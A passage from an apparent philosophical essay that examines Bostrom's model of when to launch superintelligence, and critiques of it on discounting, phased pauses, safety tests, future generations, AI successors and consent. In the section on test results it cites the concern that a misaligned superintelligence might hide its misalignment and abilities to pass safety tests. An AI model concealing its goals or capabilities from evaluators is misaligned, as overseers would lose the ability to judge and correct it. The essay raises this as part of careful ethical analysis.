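| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait is short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting then adds little safety and the model assumes that nothing else will save the people who are waiting. It is also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. For a starting risk of 95% that falls 1% a year, Bostrom reports a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

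The model's waits are too short because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40. At that rate, 2.5% of the population would die every year, or 200 million people out of eight billion, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or roughly 0.8%. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most people die when they are old, whereas the model applies the same death rate from the first year. It therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With today's actual death rate in place of *m*₀, the threshold for a risk falling 10% a year drops from 19% to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years if the death rate stays at its present level, or to around ten years if it rises as the people now alive grow older. This does not affect the 97% result, which depends only on the total years people have left.

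### Impatience and better lives

So far a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant. At a discount rate *ρ* of 3% a year, the value of a remaining life becomes 1/(*m* + *ρ*) instead of 1/*m*. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 years, and the 40 years to about 18.

This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44% when there is no safety progress and no improvement in quality. The threshold for waiting becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*). With 10% yearly progress, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for one of 50%. When progress is very slow, the wait can become absurdly long. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom gets 142 years, which in practice means never launching,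 because everyone the model is meant to benefit would be dead by then.

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the recommendations but do not overturn the basic result. That is a fair description of the moderate cases, in which safety improves by 10% a year or more. But the claim that almost any risk is worth taking is false under an ordinary discount rate, unless life after the launch is also much better.

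If life after the launch is better, the best launch date is earlier. If a year after the launch is worth twice a year now, and the discount rate stays at 3%, the limit on acceptable risk with no safety progress rises back to 72%. With 10% yearly safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. If years after the launch are ten times as good as years now, it falls to 4.1.

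But as *q*₁ grows without limit, the launch threshold approaches a ceiling of (*m*₀ + *ρ*)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*), which is about 34% for the same discount rate and rate of safety progress. Even if success meant an infinitely good life, launching at a risk of 50% would be a mistake at that rate of progress, because waiting gives people a better chance of getting that life.

Discounting can also favour speed if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people dislike waiting for it. If life is only longer, they care less about the added centuries and would rather protect the years they have. In the extreme case of an infinitely good life, raising the discount rate from zero to 3% lifts the threshold from 19% to 34%. Bostrom also considers people who value each added year less than the one before, which generally makes them more cautious.

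### Swift to harbour

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the most useful period to come just after developers have built a system that could be launched, because researchers can then probe it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence. Before such a system exists, researchers have to work with weaker models and with theories that may not carry over to it.

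His phased model splits the time before launch accordingly. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and deploying it, and safety progress during the pause starts fast and then slows:

- For the first 0.3 years, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, it falls at 25% a year.
- For five years after that, it falls at 5% or 10% a year, depending on the scenario.
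- From then on, it falls at 2% a year.

The first two stages together cut the risk by nearly half in 1.3 years. After that, the same improvement takes many years. The best pauses therefore tend to end when progress slows, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If AGI existed today and safety progress followed the slower schedule, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. A pause of 1.3 years would bring a 50% risk down to about 26%, at which point launching is the best choice in the model.

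Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, with risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. From a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come 18.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Rushing brings the productive early part of the pause sooner, so fewer people die waiting for it. But shortening Phase 1 does not help in the scenarios where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80% or more, because progress of 5% or 10% a year before AGI is still better than the 2% available late in the pause.

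This is the basis of his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and being prepared to slow down before deploying it at scale. How far to trust this advice depends on the schedule, whose rates he chose for illustration and did not estimate from data. Researchers will probably learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but nobody knows whether they will learn enough to halve the risk in 16 months.

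The case for being swift also assumes that hurrying does no damage beyond the loss of some early safety work. The model leaves out the possibility that a rushed project produces a more dangerous system than a careful one would have, or that rushing makes rivals less willing to stop later. The case also depends on the pause actually happening. Bostrom puts the leading developer a few months ahead of its competitors, so a company acting alone might manage the 3.6-month pause but probably not the 1.3-year one. If developers hurry and then cannot pause, they will have raised the risk with no later pause to reduce it.

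He also considers a world that becomes more dangerous while deployment of a finished system is delayed, for instance because weaker AI has made biological weapons easier to produce. If the death rate during the delay is twice the ordinary rate, the best waiting times are somewhat shorter. Medical progress without superintelligence would lengthen them.

### Waiting for test results

The models described so far assume that the decision-maker knows the risk. Bostrom drops this assumption in a version with safety tests. When AGI first exists, the true probability of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk, so a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone has a 40% chance of failing.

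By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the expected risk from 50% to 40%. Passing the test makes the dangerous possibilities less likely and lowers the expected risk to about 24%, while failing raises it to about 64%. Even a system with a 79% risk, the worst of the seven possibilities at that point, would pass about one time in five. The tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

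When tests are available, the best policy is to launch sooner after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers with reassuring results have less reason to keep waiting. Testing leaves the decision-maker better off in every scenario, though by less than 4%.

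Bostrom warns that testing is valuable only if decision-makers will let the results change their plans. Another difficulty is that the model assumes more dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests. Haggstrom argues, replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide both its misalignment and its abilities. If so, the most dangerous systems could be among the most likely to pass. A good result would then be weak evidence of safety, and launching sooner because of it could be a serious mistake.

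### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and each person's death rate is constant. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch when the risk reaches 48%, after about four months. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it reaches 13%, which takes almost 13 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people do.

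Many moral theories are prioritarian, meaning that they give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom thinks prioritarians should favour an earlier launch, since the worst-off tend to benefit from one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they don't have more time to wait, even though their populations are younger and this narrows the gap.

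It is less clear whether the old count as badly off. They have fewer years to look forward to, but they have already had more than the young. Bostrom does not think years already lived should weaken someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the child the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. If total lifespan is what matters, he expects the interests of older people in rich countries to get more weight on the whole, because the young can hope for decades of medical progress. In poor countries, where many infants die, he finds the answer unclear.

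A view Bostrom calls the "full cup" would favor a much later launch. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. The old would therefore gain little from longer lives, while a failed launch would deprive the young of most of what matters. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now so often involves illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health, but weaker evidence of how much anyone would value another century after living for 800 years.

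Concern for other people also affects when someone might want AI launched. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to help their grandparents. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### The dispute over counting only existing people

All these results assume a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. In his introduction to the forum version, he says that he had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, but that this work might never get done. He also writes that nobody has full control over timing, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any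 particular policy.

Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". It lets Bostrom tell anyone upset by the recommendations that they only follow from one moral perspective and are not his own. Haggstrom insists that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to postpone, perhaps forever if a premature launch kills everyone first. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He objects, too, that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

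Commenters on the forum made similar complaints. One wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and the world's survival. The commenter also predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan to support speeding up AI development, then point to the careful disclaimers when challenged.

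Bostrom replied that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or be represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for rival moral theories bargain over what to do. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to examine one part at a time. He agreed that people's wish for the world not to end needs discussing, and said it belonged in the analysis he had "lamely" set aside. He added that the patient in the surgery example would presumably make the final decision, but could still use an analysis of the trade-offs. He found the concern about being quoted selectively plausible, and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

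Another critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who wants to live and does not mind killing others to do it. The critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. This overstates the case a little, because with 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, the formula favors a gamble only if the chance of success is at least about 3%. But by the same formula, people in 1500 should have accepted a 5% chance, even if failure meant extinction and nobody alive today would have been born. Most people now would presumably be glad that their ancestors had turned that gamble down.

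The critic also complained that the paper often omits its condition that only the welfare of existing people counts, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy. Bostrom answered that the condition could hardly be more prominent, since the subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The critic did not accept this, because existing people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom's wording does differ between versions. The version on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible".

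Bostrom defended giving this much attention to a view that ignores future people by pointing out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. He had also spent years working out what follows from the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how societies make decisions. Philosophers often explore the consequences of a position without endorsing it. Another participant cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care chiefly about themselves, their families and others now alive, and argued that counting only existing people's welfare therefore comes close to what they want.

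The model gives no weight to future generations, and its recommendations are sensitive to that assumption. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, which gives an expected remaining life of about 1,121 years and a 19% risk of extinction at launch. Waiting ten years instead lowers expected remaining life to about 1,023 years and the risk to 7%. People willing to give up about 9% of their expected remaining life for the sake of future generations could therefore cut the chance of extinction by more than half. People probably do care less about distant generations than about their own families, but they would not need to value future people nearly as highly as themselves to think the longer wait worthwhile.

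## The view that early extinction would lose a future worth having

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what follows if future people count as much as the living, and argued firmly for caution. He modelled the interests of existing people more than twenty years later.

### What delay costs and what extinction costs

Bostrom's starting point seems to favour settling space quickly. Stars are burning now with nobody using their energy, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. With each year that passes before anyone settles space, some of those lives therefore become impossible.

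Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" estimates how many potential lives are lost when space colonization is delayed. It uses the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The loss is far greater if people could live as computer simulations. A star could power perhaps 10^42 operations a second and a human brain performs about 10^17, so the loss comes to about 10^29 lives per second.

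On these figures, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost anything else. Extinction would still be far worse than a delay, because it would lose the whole future, and galaxies last for billions of years while people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

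A short calculation shows where a figure like that comes from. Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years and humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to enjoy it, so that its expected length is *pT*. Waiting *d* years in order to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point gives (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) instead. The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years, *d* is about 10 million years when survival is already likely and nearly 20 million when the chance of survival is 50%.

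A certain end in a billion years does not weaken this argument, because the calculation already includes an end date. If people never left Earth and the Sun made it uninhabitable after a billion years, each year would contain far fewer lives, but reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 10 million years. If natural hazards cut humanity's expected future to a million years, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 10,000 years. A ten-year delay would outweigh it only if the expected future were shorter than about a thousand years.

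The argument is much more sensitive to discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, the entire future is worth about as much as 33 years of the present, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only four months. Bostrom assumes no discounting, as utilitarians usually do. He says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. The argument also works for someone who values goods besides happiness, such as friendship, good character or beauty, as long as these goods add up across people and do not count for less because they come later.

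The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails, rather than the value lost through delay, which the subtitle of Bostrom's paper refers to. They also tend to forget the paper's section on person-affecting views. Bostrom says there that if nobody alive today can expect to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would be a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. If people alive today have even a small chance of benefiting, they face the trade-off he models in detail in his 2026 paper, so that paper departs less from his earlier view than it seems to.

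### People who never exist

One could object that nobody misses out if humanity ends early, because the trillions of people in Bostrom's calculation are merely possible, and someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. Finneron-Burns relied on a similar idea when she argued that such people cannot reject a principle.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute what Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick assume about merely possible people. In a later reply to Finneron-Burns, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, they argue that existing can be good for someone even though it is not better for her than never existing, since if she never existed she would have no condition to compare it with. Most people think it wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, because that life would be bad for the child. It seems arbitrary to deny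 that a happy life can be good for a child in the same way. People are also grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed orders during false nuclear alarms, although many of these people would never have been born if war had broken out.

These examples make it plausible that creating people can benefit them, but they don't show that anyone has a duty to create them, and Kaczmarek and Beard accept that this further step is far more controversial. A couple who could have a happy child and decide against it have not wronged that child. Anyone who thinks the same about humanity as a whole will reject Bostrom's argument however large his numbers are, but may still have other reasons to want humanity to continue.

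### What the living need from their successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, offers a reason for this view that doesn't depend on adding up future happiness. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it, and few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and oppression.

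He expects that much of what people do would come to seem less worth doing. Cancer research would lose much of its appeal, because a cure may be a long way off and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. Political reform, new buildings and having children would lose much of their appeal too. Yet cancer researchers carry on today knowing that they may well die before anyone finds a cure, so the prospect of their own deaths does not spoil the work for them as the prospect of everyone else's would.

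The asteroid kills people's friends and children early, which is reason enough for horror. Scheffler removes this complication by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but the species will end with them. James describes a world of apathy and despair where people lose interest even in sex. Scheffler finds this picture broadly plausible, though he allows that reactions to pleasures such as food and music might vary widely.

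Scheffler's comparison between the world of James's novel and the actual one bears directly on the claim that everyone will die anyway. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. People's inability to prevent it doesn't fully explain why, because James's characters can't prevent the end of humanity either, and they regard it as a catastrophe. Scheffler infers that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival does.

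Another explanation is that the characters are disappointed because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas real people grow up knowing that they will die. Scheffler doubts that this is a full explanation, because people raised from birth as the last generation would probably never acquire much confidence in what they were doing.

Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react, and a novel is not evidence. His argument is also difficult to apply to AI, because people can only become demoralised if they know what is coming, and an AI catastrophe might give no warning. In that case nobody would live through the years of pointlessness that James describes. The argument would still show that people care about what happens after their deaths and that extinction would destroy something they care about, but not that they suffer an additional harm while they are alive.

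In *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*, Oxford University Press's extracts from the book based on these lectures, Scheffler asks why a distant end troubles people so much less than a near one. He discusses the scene in *Annie Hall* where nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if it were going to come soon after the boy's own death. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, likewise remarks that the Sun's eventual death is not stopping him from writing his article.

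The cancer example suggests that a project needs successors for as long as it takes to finish the work and for people to enjoy the results. That might be fifty years or a thousand, but it is hardly ever a billion. A certain end in a billion years therefore barely affects Scheffler's reason, while extinction this century would defeat nearly every project that depends on successors. This also means that his reason gives living people little cause to care whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion.

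### Preserving humanity and finishing what it started

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has "final" value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because of what it does for anyone. He says the same of natural wonders, cultures and great works of art. The right response to such things is to protect them, which does not require producing as many as possible. On this view, someone can want humanity to last without wanting it to be larger. Someone whose only aim is more happy lives has no reason to prefer a longer history with the same number of them, as in Handfield's comparison of New York and Swindon.

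Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, questions the comparison of humanity with works of art. People can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but they cannot preserve humanity without having children. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. This does not seem to undermine Frick's view, since a forester can replace dead trees without enlarging the forest. But the forest comparison leaves open how many people are enough to preserve humanity.

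The fact that something will eventually perish is no reason to let it perish now. We protect cathedrals from fire even though every one of them will crumble someday. So humanity's certain end in a billion years does not weaken Frick's reason for protecting it. But it is hard to say how much risk to the living an extra thousand years of humanity would justify, and we cannot work that out from humanity's final value alone.

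*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which can get closer to its goal of systematically understanding nature. Art has no comparable goal, so people can continue it but not complete it. He calls the value of continuing an endeavour perpetuation-value and the value of bringing it nearer to completion progress-value. People who contribute early are like runners in a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes, because they share in the win even though they die before it comes.

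Knutzen thinks finishing a project has value beyond making people better off. He would still find the discovery of a unified theory of physics meaningful if it left everyone's welfare unchanged. He considers the objection that this is like arranging people with lights into a pattern visible only from space, with nobody there to see it. He replies that science, unlike the pattern, pursues something of real worth and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part.

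This reason suits a finite future well because people can finish a task, or at least get as far as anyone can, whereas there could always be more happy lives. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and a billion more years would be over 3,000 times as long. But the reason no longer applies once the work is done, which Knutzen accepts, since he offers it as one of several. If superintelligence completed the sciences within a few decades, the reason would stop applying much sooner than he probably had in mind.

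### Debts to earlier generations

Extinction might also wrong the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and that causing extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think humanity would wrong earlier generations in a similar way by dying out, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

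Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also argues that wasting a gift betrays someone's trust only if the parties agreed on its use. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they would start a college fund, and they renovated the kitchen instead, they would not have betrayed her. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do have a reason to start the fund, but may also have a good enough excuse not to. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that how much the beneficiaries owe depends partly on how much they would have to give up.

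The objection that past sacrifices have already achieved enough is weaker if worthwhileness is a matter of degree. The deaths of those who fought in the Second World War have had eighty years of results, which might be enough on an all-or-nothing standard. On a standard of degree, each further good generation makes those deaths more worthwhile, and extinction in a billion years only limits how worthwhile they can become. But it is hard to believe that a soldier who died in 1944 would have a serious complaint if humanity lasted 500 million years instead of a billion. The argument is more convincing about extinction this century, which would take away much of what people hoped to secure for their grandchildren.

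### A future that might be bad

The argument so far assumes that the future would be worth having. Bostrom calls this a weak, or undemanding, assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could presumably also provide tolerable lives. But such a civilisation might still fail to provide them. Finneron-Burns describes a case she calls "Hell on Earth", in which a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government makes every life wretched. She suggests, much as Handfield did, that extinction might then be a good thing.

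Large numbers make this worry more serious. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future lies in scenarios where people or their descendants settle space, because those scenarios contain so many more beings. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of being good, worth 1 unit, and a 10% chance of being bad, worth −*x*. Its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1*x*, which is negative if the bad future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will find it easy to believe that the bad future is that bad.

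Someone who thinks the future will be bad on balance would reject the claim that early extinction adds little because humanity will go extinct anyway. On this view, the timing of extinction matters a great deal, and earlier extinction would be better.

Reasons to prevent extinction that go beyond happiness face a related puzzle. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) compares gradual extinction without early deaths to an endless future in which every life is miserable. Extinction is clearly better, and he expects Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard to agree. He then imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, and improves the lives one at a time until all of them are just barely worth living. If humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of its members, then at some point in this sequence a future with slightly more bad than good should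 be better than extinction. Defenders could avoid this result by saying that the extra value disappears whenever welfare is negative, but Fanciullo thinks any such rule would be arbitrary and prefers to count welfare alone.

It may be less damaging than he believes. People often accept a slightly unhappier life to write a book or support a cause they believe in, and a similar claim about humanity doesn't seem absurd. The puzzle also arises only when good and bad lives nearly balance. If future lives would mostly be good, both kinds of view favour survival.

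### AI as humanity's successor

If the Sun or an asteroid ended humanity, there might be nothing left on Earth that could build another civilisation. An AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist. The podcast speaker who considered extinction by AI better than extinction by disease had this difference in mind, and it could undermine the argument from astronomical waste.

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life originating on Earth, which need not be human, so a flourishing AI civilisation would preserve such life and its potential even if no humans were left. His higher estimate of the lives at stake also counts simulated minds. Finneron-Burns notes that both Bostrom and Ord would accept suitable successors of another kind as part of humanity. She also cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that people should engineer their own extinction to free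 resources for artificial minds with better lives.

One can use the point to defend faster AI development without going nearly as far as Shiller does. The death of eight billion people would still be a tragedy. But if a valuable AI civilisation followed, most of the astronomical loss would not occur, and tiny reductions in extinction risk would no longer outweigh every harm to people now alive. Faster medical progress might then justify a somewhat higher risk. Humans are unlikely to stay as they are for millions of years anyway, so the comparison is between two kinds of successor.

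The strength of this argument depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. Let *s* be its expected value as a share of the value of a future in which humanity survives. Extinction by AI then loses 1 − *s* of that future. For a civilisation that will probably survive and has a billion years ahead of it, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about (1 − *s*) × 10 million years. If *s* is 90%, that is a million years. It falls to ten years only when *s* reaches 99.9999%. So for anyone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting, the prospect of AI successors removes the case for a long delay only if their future is expected to be almost exactly as good as humanity's own, or better.

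Some people may think artificial successors would be better than humans, since they might need fewer resources and suffer less. But people might also treat such minds badly, and Mogensen raises the prospect of computer-based minds that humans view primarily as tools. The possible advantages support replacing humans only if the successors would be conscious and have good aims.

Nobody knows whether machines that replaced people would be conscious. The value Bostrom has in mind consists of things like "sentient beings living worthwhile lives". A civilisation of machines could fill the galaxy with laboratories and power stations without any of them feeling anything, and on his account it would be worth little or nothing. When Finneron-Burns imagines machines replacing people, she stipulates that they are conscious and have emotions, which is what would be in doubt.

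An AI that had killed eight billion people would have shown little concern for conscious beings. It might still treat its own kind well, as human conquerors have sometimes done, but it might equally create vast numbers of minds that suffer. An AI that replaced humanity by force would therefore be among the least promising successors.

Finneron-Burns rejects replacing humans with machines even if the machines would flourish. She would reserve the word "humanity" for human beings who have reason, culture and flourishing lives, and she regards intelligent life without humans as no better than extinction. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Who writes the symphonies may not matter to the cosmos, but people feel a kinship with their own kind. This explains well why people would resist being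 replaced, though it won't persuade someone who thinks ethics should be neutral between humans and other minds.

A future with AI but no humans might satisfy some of the reasons for avoiding extinction that do not depend on counting happy lives, but not others. An AI could finish the scientific work Knutzen cares about, and conscious machines might share the capacities for art, morality and rational thought Frick values in humanity. But people who made sacrifices for their descendants did not make them for machines that would kill those descendants. And many of the traditions Scheffler describes would not survive the communities that practise them, even if an AI kept perfect records of both.

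## The view that a natural death does not license an imposed risk

Bostrom's model counts a lost year of life the same whether a disease or a company causes the loss. Many people would say that the cause matters even when the losses are equal in size. A woman who dies of a heart attack suffers a misfortune, but if her neighbour kills her, he also wrongs her, and he can't defend himself by saying that her heart would have failed eventually. Likewise, the fact that everyone will die naturally doesn't give anyone permission to risk killing them sooner. This objection doesn't depend on how long humanity would otherwise last or on the value of future generations.

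### Killing and letting die

Killing someone means starting a process that ends in her death, while letting her die means failing to stop a process that one did not start. Most people think killing is much harder to justify. The standard example is a surgeon with five patients who each need a different organ. If he can't find donors and the five die, nobody calls him a murderer. If he kills a healthy visitor and uses the organs to save them, he is a murderer, even though four more people survive. Some philosophers think the distinction has no importance of its own and that such killings are wrong only because of side effects, such as frightening people away from hospitals, but they then have to accept that the killing would be right if nobody found out.

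The Sun makes no choices, so it neither kills nor lets die in the relevant sense. If it makes Earth uninhabitable in a billion years, people could at most be guilty of failing to prevent the deaths, and only if prevention was possible. A developer who launches a superintelligence that kills everyone has started the process that led to the deaths. The developer would not have intended them, and the AI might have done the killing, but the developer would still bear some of the blame, just as someone who releases a tiger into a crowded street is partly to blame for the people it kills.

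One could try to add the distinction to Bostrom's formula as a weight. Suppose that a year of life destroyed by a launch counts *k* times as much as a year that a launch would have added. Each person loses 40 years if the launch fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so launching comes out ahead when

*x* < 1,360/(1,360 + 40*k*).

This gives the familiar 97% with *k* = 1, 77% with *k* = 10, and 25% with *k* = 100. To rule out a 1% risk, *k* would have to be about 3,400. Treating killing as somewhat worse than letting die therefore changes the result little. People who reject the gamble on these grounds need to claim instead that one may not do certain things to others without their permission, even when the total benefit is large.

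The AI case also differs from the organ case in the developer's favor. The visitor gets nothing from his own death, whereas everyone exposed to a launch might also receive the longer life. The developer is therefore more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for the patient's own good than one who steals organs. Such an operation is usually permissible, but only if the patient has agreed.

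### Surgery without the patient's agreement

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison chooses for himself, whereas a developer would be choosing for eight billion people. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating on her against her will, even if the operation is in her interest and succeeds. Likewise, if a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy, people would have a reason to agree to it, but that doesn't mean they have agreed.

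Doctors operate on unconscious patients in emergencies because they assume the patients would want it. Someone might argue that humanity is in a similar position, since nobody can explain the options to eight billion people. But most people can be asked what they want, and doctors may not presume consent when they have good evidence that the patient would refuse. Patients also expect their surgeon to have no large personal stake in operating, but Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful AI launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory.

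In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman could not know the probability of catastrophe, he had eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and, unlike the driver, he had not asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back.

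He is less convincing about the stakes, because the possible gains and losses from AI are both larger than in the taxi example. If jumping the bridge offered each passenger 1,400 years instead of five minutes, some would probably accept a 1% risk. The example is a better argument for asking the passengers than for predicting their answer. GPT-5 has since come out without killing everyone, but that doesn't show that anyone was entitled to take the risk.

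Häggström doesn't think the medical rule can simply carry over to technology that affects everyone. He cites a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal can stop any large project, and most of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. If people have no veto, some will bear risks they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks it misleading to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it, though neither condition held when he was writing. He thinks companies would need this consent even if no catastrophe followed, because success would transform the labour market and the rest of society.

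In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he concedes might be going too far.

A majority vote is a weaker kind of permission than a patient's signature. If 60% of eight billion people voted for a launch, the other 3.2 billion would be exposed to the risk against their will. Democracies often impose risks on minorities, most obviously when they go to war, but they also recognise rights that a majority may not vote away. Children would be exposed without having a vote, and the world has no common electorate. Voters would also be hard to inform, because AI researchers themselves put the risk at anything from 10% to 70%. This last problem is the easiest to deal with, because patients can consent to an operation with uncertain odds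 as long as the surgeon admits the uncertainty. Even an imperfect vote would be much closer to Bostrom's surgery comparison than a decision by one company's board.

### Killing 97% of people for certain

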